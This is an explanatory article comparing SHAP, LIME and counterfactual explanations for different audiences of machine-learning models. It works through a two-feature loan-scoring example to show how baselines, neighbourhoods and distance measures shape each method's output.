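# Which explanation method suits which reader: SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations for developers, domain experts and lay users

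## Explaining a model's decision, and who asks for the explanation

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan or the most likely diagnosis for a patient. Each input, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. In machine learning, developers choose the model's general form and a learning procedure instead of writing out the rule that leads from the features to the output. The procedure uses past cases to set the model's internal numbers. Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers can usually look up these numbers but are still often the first to ask for explanations, because the numbers interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how a particular input became a particular output.

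People who want to understand a model's decisions can either build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, or keep a complex model and explain it afterwards. Christoph Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his handbook on interpretable machine learning, calls a method post-hoc if people apply it after training the model. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are all post-hoc methods. They can work on many types of model because they need little more than the ability to feed in cases and see the outputs.

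An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. SHAP and LIME both produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in a prediction. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a baseline among the features, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs near the case in question and reports the simple model's weights. A counterfactual explanation instead states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

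Banks and insurers already use such methods widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. Of those firms, 81% used some explainability method, most often a general ranking of features by importance or Shapley values, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. These figures don't show who reads the explanations. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews suggesting that many organisations want to give users insight into their models, but that in practice only their developers look at the explanations.

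### The loan example

A bank scores loan applicants on two features. Stable income, I, is 1 if the applicant has one and 0 if not. Savings, S, is 1 or 0 in the same way. The model is

score = 20 + 30I + 20S + 20IS

and the bank approves any application that scores 50 or more. The last term adds 20 points only when an applicant has both income and savings, so the two together are worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

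| Stable income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 | refused |
| no | yes | 40 | refused |
| yes | no | 50 | approved |
| yes | yes | 90 | approved |

The applicant in this example has neither, scores 20 and is refused. Unlike a real credit model, this one can be read at a glance, so a reader can check any explanation of the refusal against the formula and see what the explanation got right and what it left out.

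Different people will ask different questions about even this small model. A developer might ask whether the extra 20 points for having both features reflect how borrowers behave or a quirk of the data. A loan officer might ask whether income should count for so much more than savings. The applicant will probably want to know what to do next, and the second row of the table is the most useful for that because it shows that saving money will not be enough.

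Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, calls a system opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. On this view, no model is opaque in itself, and the same explanation can make a model clear to its developer but leave it just as opaque to a person whose application it rejected.

### Three groups of readers

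In their workshop paper *Can we do better explanations?*, Ribera and Lapedriza (2019) gave an early, clear account of the division of readers into developers, domain experts and lay users. They criticised research on explainable AI for paying too little attention to who the explanations were for. They sorted readers by goals, background and relationship with the product, and proposed a different kind of explanation for each group.

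Developers and AI researchers, including software developers and data analysts, create the system. They want to check that it works as it should and to improve it. Ribera and Lapedriza propose that this group inspect the model itself and simulate it with proxy models, which are simpler models that imitate it. They reason that these readers can cope with code, data structures and statistical deviations. LIME, which they mention as an example elsewhere in the paper, is a proxy-model method.

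Domain experts are specialists in the field that the model's decisions concern. Ribera and Lapedriza give physicists and lawyers as examples, while later authors most often use a physician with a diagnostic model. Domain experts can help developers by spotting failures, but their main goal is to learn from the system, either to make better decisions or to form hypotheses about general rules. For these readers, Ribera and Lapedriza propose a natural-language conversation or an interactive visualisation that uses the vocabulary of the discipline and lets the expert decide when and how to question the explanation.

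Lay users are the people who receive the decision, such as a refused loan applicant or a patient with a diagnosis. They want to understand a decision about themselves, a goal that Ribera and Lapedriza connect with the "right to explanation" in European data protection law. Following the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, they divide this goal into understanding why the decision was made, having grounds to contest it, and seeing what could change the result in future. Ribera and Lapedriza propose giving users several counterfactuals so that they can pick the one that best fits their situation. The refused applicant would have little choice, because a stable income is enough to get the loan and any change that works must involve income.

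Ribera and Lapedriza also say that the explainer's purpose in giving domain experts an explanation is to get the system adopted. That is the goal of whoever supplies the system. The expert has to decide whether to adopt it, and for that decision an explanation that exposes a bad model is as valuable as one that supports a good model. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, separate these goals. They list acceptance as something that deployers want, the managers who bring a system into an organisation, and they say that the people who work with the system need to trust it neither too little nor too much.

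Users can also reject a system for reasons that no explanation of the model addresses. Upol Ehsan, a researcher on explainable AI, describes a case in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. A technology company had built a system to help security analysts tidy up their firewall settings. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, but the analysts ignored it. Ehsan found that they resented carrying all the blame if it was wrong. They wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and use rose sharply when the company added a record of this. This is one consultant's account of one project, and it gives no figures. However, SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all describe the model, so none of them could have shown the analysts what their colleagues had done.

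Ribera and Lapedriza base their 2019 proposal on a literature review and the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that a cooperative speaker gives true information, in the right quantity, relevant to the listener and in a clear manner. They hold that truthfulness should be the same for everybody, while quantity, relevance and manner should vary with the audience. The advice is sensible, but they ran no experiment, so their remark that counterfactuals are very likely to generate trust among lay users is a prediction. They also suggest a different test of success for each group.

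The paper's three proposals also differ in kind. It proposes a form of access to the model for developers, a medium for domain experts, and a type of content for lay users. These can be combined, so a doctor could receive counterfactuals in a conversation. The paper does not mention SHAP, so using it to rate SHAP against counterfactuals requires an inference that the paper does not make.

### People who fit more than one group

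Goals, background and relationship with the product usually go together. Where they come apart, the three groups stop giving clear guidance.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a data scientist's loan application. She has a developer's background, but she did not build this model and cannot change it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) classify people by their role in relation to a system, and stress that one person can hold several roles. They would call her a decision-subject. In that role, she wants to challenge or reverse the refusal. Her training affects how she reads the bank's explanation, and might be expected to make her a more careful reader.

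There is some evidence against that assumption. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots performing identical actions on a simulated rescue mission. One robot gave reasons in plain English, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the values its algorithm assigned to the possible actions. Participants overall ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. But the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were 2.15 times as great among the AI students as among the online workers, and the students judged it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, for different reasons, and the students were more prone to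 this.

The study used students in place of developers and tested robots' running commentary, so it does not show how a working data scientist would read a SHAP chart. But it gives reason not to assume that technical training keeps people from being over-impressed by numbers.

A doctor who writes code is hard to classify because their background is mixed. Suresh and colleagues object to placing people on a single line from novice to expert. They distinguish formal knowledge (textbook theory), instrumental knowledge (skill with tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience), and each of these can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. The coding doctor has formal and instrumental knowledge of medicine and instrumental knowledge of machine learning, but perhaps no formal knowledge of machine learning. Such a person can run a SHAP package in an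 afternoon without knowing what baseline the numbers refer to, a risk that neither "developer" nor "domain expert" describes.

The doctor's role also changes with the task. Tomsett and colleagues class medical professionals as creators when they help to build a system and as operators when they use it on a patient. They debated who makes the decision in the second case but could not settle it, because the doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, yet the patient ultimately chooses it.

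Recent papers disagree about whether domain experts need local or global explanations. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, recommend local explanations for doctors and bankers because these readers are concerned with the case in front of them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds nearly the opposite: people with deep knowledge of a field can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of single recommendations and care more about how the model works overall. Both could be right at different times. Experts may need a global explanation while a hospital or bank is considering whether to rely on a model, and a local one when a particular output looks odd. Ribera and Lapedriza's goal for domain experts, learning how the system draws its inferences, is closer to the global side, because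 an explanation of one refused loan does little to serve it.

A loan officer has to pass an explanation on to the customer. In the loan scenario of Tomsett and colleagues, the employee who deals with the customer only communicates the decision, and more senior staff determine its logic. Zednik, using the same scenario, concludes that a bank teller can operate the system knowing little more than what kind of entry goes in each field and which output to pass to the back office. But that isn't enough to answer a customer who asks why a decision was made. Suresh and colleagues cite an interview in which the head of AI at a bank with automated credit evaluation described the need to justify such decisions to customers. In the 58 papers on interpretability they reviewed, the need to justify or explain an action appeared in 21, the same number as the need to debug or improve a model.

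So the officer reads the explanation on someone else's behalf, and it must still be useful when retold. Suppose the officer correctly tells the refused applicant that the model gives credit for income and for savings, and that the application showed neither. The applicant saves for a year, applies again, scores 40 and is refused again. To prevent this, the officer would have needed both the applicant's counterfactual and the specialist's overview, and to understand how the two fit together well enough to answer a follow-up question. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) includes a class of go-betweens, but they are data analysts who translate results for domain experts. Its other two classes are domain experts and data scientists, so the loan applicant belongs to none of the three.

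### Other ways of dividing readers

The three-way division is still in use. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) divides audiences into developers and researchers, domain experts such as doctors and bankers, and lay users together with affected parties. Other authors divide them differently, and their reasons affect what a rating for "experts" or "users" can mean.

Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also use three classes, but they put AI experts and domain experts together in one. They argue that both kinds of expert use explanations to check a system, and that neither usually wants to change a decision for personal benefit. A doctor, for example, may ask for a counterfactual only to understand why a patient counts as low risk for heart disease. The second class is institutions such as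 banks and hospitals, which need to validate the systems they buy, meet legal requirements and keep their customers' trust. The third is non-experts, such as patients and loan applicants, and it is the only class to which Hashemi and colleagues assign the purpose of changing an outcome.

The merger is reasonable for that purpose but unhelpful for others. Hashemi and colleagues themselves say that, given the same diagnostic system, an AI expert would examine the algorithm and a doctor would examine the medical content, so an explanation format that suits one task may not suit the other.

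Langer and colleagues start instead with what people want from a system. From more than 100 publications they listed nearly thirty needs, including fairness, accountability, usability and the ability to find bugs, and matched these to five classes of people: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In this scheme a loan officer is a user and the applicant is an affected party, but Ribera and Lapedriza call the applicant the lay *user*, so the term is easy to misread when comparing studies. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sources only assert that explanations meet the need in question. Where a source did not say who has the need, they assigned it themselves, using what they call "mostly common-sense" mappings.

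They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a need such as fairness: enabling someone to judge whether the model is fair, and making it fair. An explanation can do the first for an applicant but cannot do the second, though it may help someone else fix the model.

The following table lines the main divisions up by the part people play.

| Division | Builds the model | Uses it at work | Receives its decisions | Further classes |
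|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | creators | operators, executors | decision-subjects | data-subjects, examiners |
| Ribera and Lapedriza | developers and AI researchers | domain experts | lay users | none |
| Langer and colleagues | developers | users | affected parties | deployers, regulators |
| Hashemi and colleagues | experts | experts | non-experts | institutions |
| Dhar and colleagues | developers | operators | subjects | validators |

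Most of the people Ribera and Lapedriza's scheme omits are those who check a system from outside. Tomsett and colleagues call them examiners, while Dhar and colleagues call them validators and include advocacy groups. For example, an auditor at a financial regulator has some knowledge of both the technology and lending and wants to know whether a bank's model discriminates, but is neither its developer nor a recipient of its decisions. The scheme also omits the group Tomsett and colleagues call data-subjects. In the bank's case, these are the past borrowers whose records it used to train the model, and they may never learn that the model exists.

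Dhar and colleagues use named groups but acknowledge that one person can belong to more than one. For example, they count a developer as a validator while that developer is taking part in an audit. They record each group's domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goal, and warn that job titles can make people seem different when their goals are the same.

Suresh and colleagues go further and separate what readers know from what they want to do. The objectives in their framework include debugging a model, complying with regulations, deciding how to act on an output, justifying an action and contesting a decision, and any reader may have any of them. For example, lawyers and activists contest decisions, as do the people affected by them. This framework produces too many combinations of knowledge and objective for a three-column table of ratings.

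Hashemi and colleagues hold that non-experts are in no position to debug a system and know too little to validate it. Suresh and colleagues disagree, arguing that people close to a situation often notice errors that developers miss. The loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose the refused applicant has a stable income from two part-time jobs, but the bank's form recorded it as I = 0. With the correct entry, the score would be 50 and the bank would approve the loan. The developer sees a model that follows the formula correctly, and the loan officer sees an ordinary refusal. Only the applicant can recognize that the input is wrong, and only if the explanation mentions income.

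## What SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations compute

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods all run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and record the resulting scores. They differ in how they choose those versions and in what they report about the scores.

### SHAP

The Shapley value divides what a team has earned among its members. Members may be worth more together than apart, so what one of them adds depends on who has already joined. The Shapley value deals with this by letting the team assemble in every possible order, noting what each member adds on joining, and taking the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to a single prediction, with the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. The attribution of feature j is

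φ(j) = Σ w(T) × [v(T with j) − v(T)], where w(T) = t! × (n − t − 1)! / n!

Here T is any set of features that leaves out j, and Σ adds up the results for all such sets, including the empty one. The model has n features, and t of them are in T. v(T) is the model's output when only the features in T have the applicant's own values, so the square brackets contain the change in output when feature j also takes the applicant's value. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The weight w(T) is the fraction of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in T come before j. With two features, both weights are 1/2.

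Most models cannot run with an input missing, so computing v(T) requires choosing values for the absent features. The simplest choice is to use the values of a reference case, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a single-reference value function. Suppose the reference is an applicant with a stable income and savings, who scores 90. The refused applicant scores 20, which leaves a gap of −70 to divide between the two features. Removing these features from the reference applicant one at a time, in either order, turns that applicant into the refused one.

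| Order | Effect of removing income | Effect of removing savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| income first | 90 to 40: −50 | 40 to 20: −20 | −70 |
| savings first | 50 to 20: −30 | 90 to 50: −40 | −70 |
| average of the two | −40 | −30 | −70 |

The last row is the SHAP explanation: −40 for income and −30 for savings. Added to the baseline, the attributions equal the prediction (90 − 40 − 30 = 20). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and define two others. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that among attributions that add up to the prediction in this way, only the Shapley formula has all three properties. This theorem is the main argument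 for SHAP over its rivals, but it determines only how to average the differences, not how to define v(T).

SHAP splits the 20-point bonus for having both features equally between them, so the 30 points for income become 40 and the 20 points for savings become 30. A reader who sees only −40 and −30 cannot tell that 10 points of each depend on the other feature. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, argue against the equal split because one feature may deserve more of the credit if the joint effect begins as soon as that feature starts to change. They divide the joint effect by following it through intermediate values. On German Credit, a widely used set of loan data, this changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases.

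The choice of baseline matters more in the loan example. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes the usual baseline as either an average output or the output for an input that makes sense in the field. The next table compares explanations of the same refusal under three baselines. The second baseline assumes that the four kinds of applicant are equally common and replaces absent features with values drawn at random from them.

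| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| applicant with both features | 90 | −40 | −30 |
| average applicant | 50 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| applicant with a stable income only | 50 | −30 | 0 |

All three rows are correct SHAP explanations of the same decision by the same model. They explain why the applicant scored lower than a strong candidate, the average candidate and someone who only just got the loan, respectively. The last two rows have the same baseline score, yet savings contribute 12.5 points to the gap in one and nothing in the other. The third row is probably closest to what a refused applicant wants to know, but the method does not determine the baseline, and a chart of the attributions alone would not show which one the bank had used.

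Using an average as the baseline raises a further problem when features are correlated. Suppose that half of the bank's past applicants had both features and half had neither, which makes the average score 55. One way to leave out savings is to draw a value at random from all past applicants, whatever the applicant's income. This gives −20 for income and −15 for savings, but it involves scoring people with only one of the two features, and the bank has never seen such an applicant. The other way is to draw only from past applicants who match on the features already in T. Anyone without a stable income then has no savings either, so once one feature is known, the other adds nothing, and each gets −17.5. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way, but several of their methods for estimating it assume that features are independent, which amounts to using the first. Sarpong and Commey point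 out that the two ways agree only if the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that anyone who publishes attributions should state them.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. LIME was designed to explain any classifier. Even if a model's overall behaviour is very complicated, a straight-line approximation may describe it well close to one case, so LIME approximates the model around single cases rather than describing the whole of it in simple terms. The procedure has four steps.

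1. Make many altered versions of the case by changing some of its parts at random. For a text this means deleting words, and for a photograph, greying out patches.
2. Run the complex model on each altered version and record the output.
3. Give each altered version a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, taking the weights into account, and report its coefficients.

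In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case to explain, z is an altered version of it, and f is the complex model. The squared difference measures how badly g approximates f at z. The weight π(z) depends on D, the distance between x and z, and on σ (sigma), the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a version at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a version at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02, so the second barely affects the fit. Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of words in an explanation, and suggested adapting the limit to how many a reader can handle.

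In the loan example, the sample can include all four possible applicants. The simple model is a constant plus one weight for income and one for savings. An applicant who differs from the refused applicant in one feature is at distance 1, and the applicant with both features is at distance 1.41 (the square root of 2).

LIME's weights for income and savings are 30 and 20 with a very narrow neighbourhood, 35.4 and 25.4 with σ at 1, and 40 and 30 if all four applicants count equally. The weights rise because of the bonus for having both features. The only applicant with both is also the farthest away, so a narrow neighbourhood leaves the bonus out almost entirely. The simple model has no term for combinations, so as the neighbourhood widens, it can only account for the bonus by raising the two weights.

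LIME's weights are positive here and SHAP's attributions are negative, though both describe the same refusal. LIME's 30 is the amount a stable income would add, while SHAP's −40 is the amount the lack of one subtracts compared with the reference. A reader who knows one format could easily misread the other.

LIME's numbers also don't have to add up to the prediction. The narrow fit is exact for the refused applicant and for those with one feature, but it gives the applicant with both features a score of 70 instead of 90. The equal-weight fit is off by 5 points for everybody, so the refused applicant gets 15 instead of 20. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful straight-line explanation. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the sample and showing the reader the result.

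The equal-weight figures of 40 and 30 match the sizes of the SHAP attributions, and this is no accident. With two yes-or-no features, the fit averages the same steps that SHAP averages. In larger models the match disappears, but Lundberg and Lee worked out a weighting that restores it. Under their scheme, called Kernel SHAP, a set of t features out of n has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, t) × t × (n − t)]

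where C(n, t) is the number of different sets of that size. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the baseline and the applicant's own score. In the loan example, removing income alone from the reference applicant costs 50 points and removing savings alone costs 40. These add up to 90, but the gap is only 70. The fit has to make up the difference of 20, and because the two sets have equal weight it takes 10 off each, arriving at 40 and 30 again.

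SHAP can therefore be computed as a form of LIME whose weights follow from theory. Lundberg and Lee consider this an advantage because LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. LIME users choose the width σ, the distance measure, the number of samples and the number of features to report. Kernel SHAP users don't need to choose a width, but they still have to choose a baseline.

### Counterfactual explanations

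Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as one in which every variable outside the stated change keeps its value. Ideally the change is as small as possible. To find it, they search for the input x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output and the second is a penalty for straying from the person's actual data. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between them, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

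For the refused applicant, the target is 50 and each changed feature counts as a distance of 1. Changing nothing misses the target by 30 points, so the formula gives 900λ. A stable income alone meets the target exactly and gives 1. Savings alone miss it by 10 points and give 100λ + 1. Having both overshoots it by 40 points and gives 1,600λ + 2, because the formula penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. When λ is greater than 1/900, a stable income alone gives the lowest value, and the explanation is: "If you had had a stable income, your score would have been 50 and you would have got the loan."

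The smallest change is easy to identify when features are yes-or-no, but when they are quantities on different scales, the distance measure can decide what a counterfactual explanation recommends. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the model predicted slightly above-average results. The researchers then searched for changes that would have made the prediction exactly average. Using ordinary squared distance, the search lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score, because grade averages span a much smaller range, so changes in them add little to the distance. For another student, it produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

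They recommended adding up the absolute changes instead, and dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people. With that distance, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed, to 34. Sums of absolute changes tend to favour altering only a few features, which makes the explanation shorter. The formula fails for a yes-or-no feature if most people share the same value, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by it.

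#### Several counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may name a change that is out of the person's reach while an easier one exists. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several, which they obtained by starting the search from different random points. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built variety into the search itself. Their method, DiCE, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and minimises

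average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

The average miss is zero once every counterfactual is safely past the decision threshold, so unlike the earlier formula, it does not penalize overshooting. Any change to a yes-or-no feature counts as a distance of 1. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they differ only in one yes-or-no feature.

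Suppose the refused applicant asks for two counterfactuals. With the paper's settings (λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1), listing "stable income" twice gives a total of 0.5. Listing "stable income" and "stable income and savings" gives an average distance of 1.5 and a diversity score of 0.75, so the total is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.75 = 0. DiCE prefers the second list because its total is lower. That list is more varied but no more useful, because the savings in its second entry are unnecessary. DiCE has a clean-up step that undoes unneeded changes, but only for continuous features such as income in dollars. The person running DiCE can also set a permitted range for each feature or specify which features may change.

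Mothilal and colleagues estimated how much someone could learn about a model from a list of counterfactuals. They replaced the human reader with a simple program that gives each new case the label of the nearest example it was given. With ten counterfactuals or fewer, the program reproduced the model's decisions around a case about as well as LIME's linear model, which was fitted to 5,000 samples. They presented this as a best case for a reader who reasons consistently from examples, and said that experiments with people would have to follow.

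#### Changes that a person can make

For Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, the central question is whether a person can get a different decision at all. They search for an action a, a list of changes to the person's features, that minimises

cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where x is the person's current data, +1 stands for approval and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. A(x) excludes changes to fixed features such as age, and it can rule out changes in one direction, such as losing a degree. The cost function measures difficulty by how far a person would have to move relative to other people. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income, for instance, can count as easier than going from the 90th to the 95th.

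"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" uses an integer program to find changes that would reverse a refusal. An integer program is a type of optimisation problem for which software can find the best answer or prove that none exists. Running it repeatedly, each time excluding the combinations of features already found, produces a flipset, a list of alternative ways to gain approval. The paper's invented example for a refused borrower includes cutting the number of credit cards from five to three and reducing debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

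This approach differs from the others mainly in that it can prove that no answer exists. When a search like DiCE finds nothing, it may have missed an answer. Suppose the refused applicant is unable to work, so that A(x) leaves out income. Then only savings can change, which raises the score only to 40, and the program proves that this person has no way to get the loan under the bank's model. The method covers only linear classifiers. It would work for the loan example, because "approve anyone with a stable income" is a linear rule that gives the same decisions as the scores. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a local linear approximation like LIME's, but the proof would no longer hold.

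#### Counterfactuals that cover a range of inputs

All of these counterfactual searches return single points. If a bank tells someone to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, that person will naturally assume that $15,000 would also work, and that being two years older by then won't matter. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that neither assumption follows from the counterfactual, and that either could be false if the model is complicated.

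A newer type of counterfactual includes this information. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates it with a model that has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if the third is 1 or if the first two are both 1. When only the first feature is 1, the output is 0, and switching either the second or the third to 1 changes it. The two options are equally close to the original input under any distance that counts changed features. But switching the second feature works only if the first stays at 1, while switching the third works whatever the values of the other two. The new explanations list the features to change and those that must stay as they are, and guarantee the result for every input that matches both. In the loan example, a stable income guarantees approval with or without savings. In tests on tree-based models and neural networks,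 these explanations generally required no more changes than popular methods that return a single point.

### A large attribution does not mean a different decision

When the reference applicant has both features, SHAP assigns 30 of the 70 missing points to savings. Savings alone would raise the refused applicant's score by only 20 points, from 20 to 40. An applicant who expects the full 30 points would wrongly conclude that savings are enough to reach the pass mark of 50.

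The arithmetic goes wrong because 30 is an average over two situations. Removing savings subtracts 40 points if income is present and 20 if it is not. The applicant has no stable income, so only the 20 applies. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives 20 and would lead to the right forecast, but with equal weights it gives 30 and would lead to the same mistake as SHAP.

Even with a correct figure for the points, the applicant would also need to know the threshold. At a threshold of 50, savings never affect the decision, because the bank approves every applicant with a stable income and refuses all others. If the bank lowered the threshold to 40, savings alone would be enough for approval, but the scores and every SHAP and LIME figure for the refusal would stay the same.

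Mothilal and colleagues used the example of a rejected borrower in 2019 to argue that changing the most important feature may not be enough to reverse a decision, and that the feature may be one nobody can change, such as race. Ustun and colleagues likewise argued that methods for explaining predictions don't give useful information about recourse.

One possible remedy is to explain the decision instead of the score. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, SHAP with the same reference applicant gives −1 to income and 0 to savings, which agrees with the counterfactual. But this hides the effect of savings on the score, which a developer or loan officer may want to know about. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Rule of Thumb* that in models with many features, a yes-or-no output often stays the same when only a few inputs change, so methods that work by altering inputs have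 little to measure. Whoever runs SHAP or LIME therefore has to choose which output to explain, as well as a baseline or a neighbourhood.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a factor had no effect because the counterfactual leaves it out. The refused applicant's counterfactual does not mention savings, though they are worth 20 points to that applicant and 40 to someone with a stable income. In a more serious case, from Wachter and colleagues' work on law school data, the counterfactuals for black students included being white, which showed that the predictions for those students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, so a white student could wrongly conclude that race played no part.

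### From single cases to the whole model

SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so you can combine the values for many people. The next table does this for the four kinds of applicant, using the average applicant (score 50) as the baseline.

| Applicant | Score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 20 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| savings only | 40 | −22.5 | +12.5 |
| stable income only | 50 | +17.5 | −17.5 |
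| both | 90 | +22.5 | +17.5 |
| average size, ignoring signs | | 20 | 15 |

With this baseline, the plain average is zero for both features because some applicants' gains cancel others' losses. The usual solution is to average the absolute values instead, which gives 20 for income and 15 for savings, and to rank the features by the result. A developer can see from this ranking that income matters somewhat more to the scores, but not that the effects of income and savings depend on each other. A swarm plot, which has a dot for every applicant and every feature, shows more of this. In the savings column, applicants with savings would have dots at +12.5 and +17.5, and the spread would hint that the effect of savings depends on something else. Neither the averages nor the plot would show that savings never change a decision.

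Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to give a general view of a model in another way. They assumed that a person has time for only a few explanations, and wrote a procedure to choose them. It scores each feature's importance from its weights across all the cases, then repeatedly adds the case that contributes the most total importance from features not yet covered, so that the reader doesn't keep seeing the same features.

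A 2016 experiment tested the procedure with online workers, who had to choose the better of two text classifiers, one of which relied on accidental features of its data. The flawed classifier scored higher on the standard test (94.0% accuracy against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw explanations for six documents. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier, and noticeably better when the procedure chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. A few local explanations can therefore help people judge a whole model, but how well they do so depends on which ones people see.

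A counterfactual describes a single applicant, and there is no obvious way to average one person's "get a stable income" with another's "pay off $2,000 of debt". But it is possible to count how many people have a counterfactual available. Ustun and colleagues look for the easiest route to approval for every refused person in a data set, then report how many people have one and how hard it is.

In one of their 2018 experiments, Ustun and colleagues used data on 30,000 credit card customers to train a series of models, each pushed harder to use fewer features. Accuracy barely changed, but the median difficulty rose from 0.20 to 0.39, so the typical person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles instead of 20. Some customers lost every route to approval because of a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which no one can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggested replacing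 it with a feature for recent defaults. This global finding is useful to a developer or regulator, but reaching it takes thousands of counterfactuals, and a customer who receives one of them learns nothing about the other customers.

### Computing time

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every possible set of features. Ten features make 1,024 sets and thirty make more than a billion, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, *ExplainBench* (2025) describes a shortcut called TreeSHAP, which computes exact values in a time that does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

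According to Rawal and colleagues, SHAP by default calls the model about 500 extra times to explain one prediction, and LIME calls it about 5,000 times. These calls hardly matter for a small model on the bank's own computers, but they can make explanations too expensive to use with a commercial language model that is billed per call.

Recent papers differ on whether LIME or SHAP is slower, though the methods' default settings suggest that LIME is. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) reports about 14.6 seconds per explanation for LIME and 53.7 seconds for Kernel SHAP on a model for tabular data. LIME used 500 altered cases, while Kernel SHAP used 64 samples with a background of 32 reference rows, which would come to around 2,000 model runs if every sample was combined with every row. In tests on recommender systems, *From Top-1 to Top-K*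 (2026) found times of 0.02 to 0.04 seconds for a version of LIME and 0.05 to 2.1 seconds for SHAP. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as needing more computation than TreeSHAP and other versions of SHAP made for particular types of model. A table that rates one method as slow and the other as fast therefore reflects particular software and settings.

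The run time of counterfactual searches varies just as much. In 2018, Ustun and colleagues' method took less than a tenth of a second per person, but only for linear models. DiCE was among the slowest methods compared in *ExDBSCAN* (2026), which used counterfactuals to explain how an algorithm had sorted cases into clusters.

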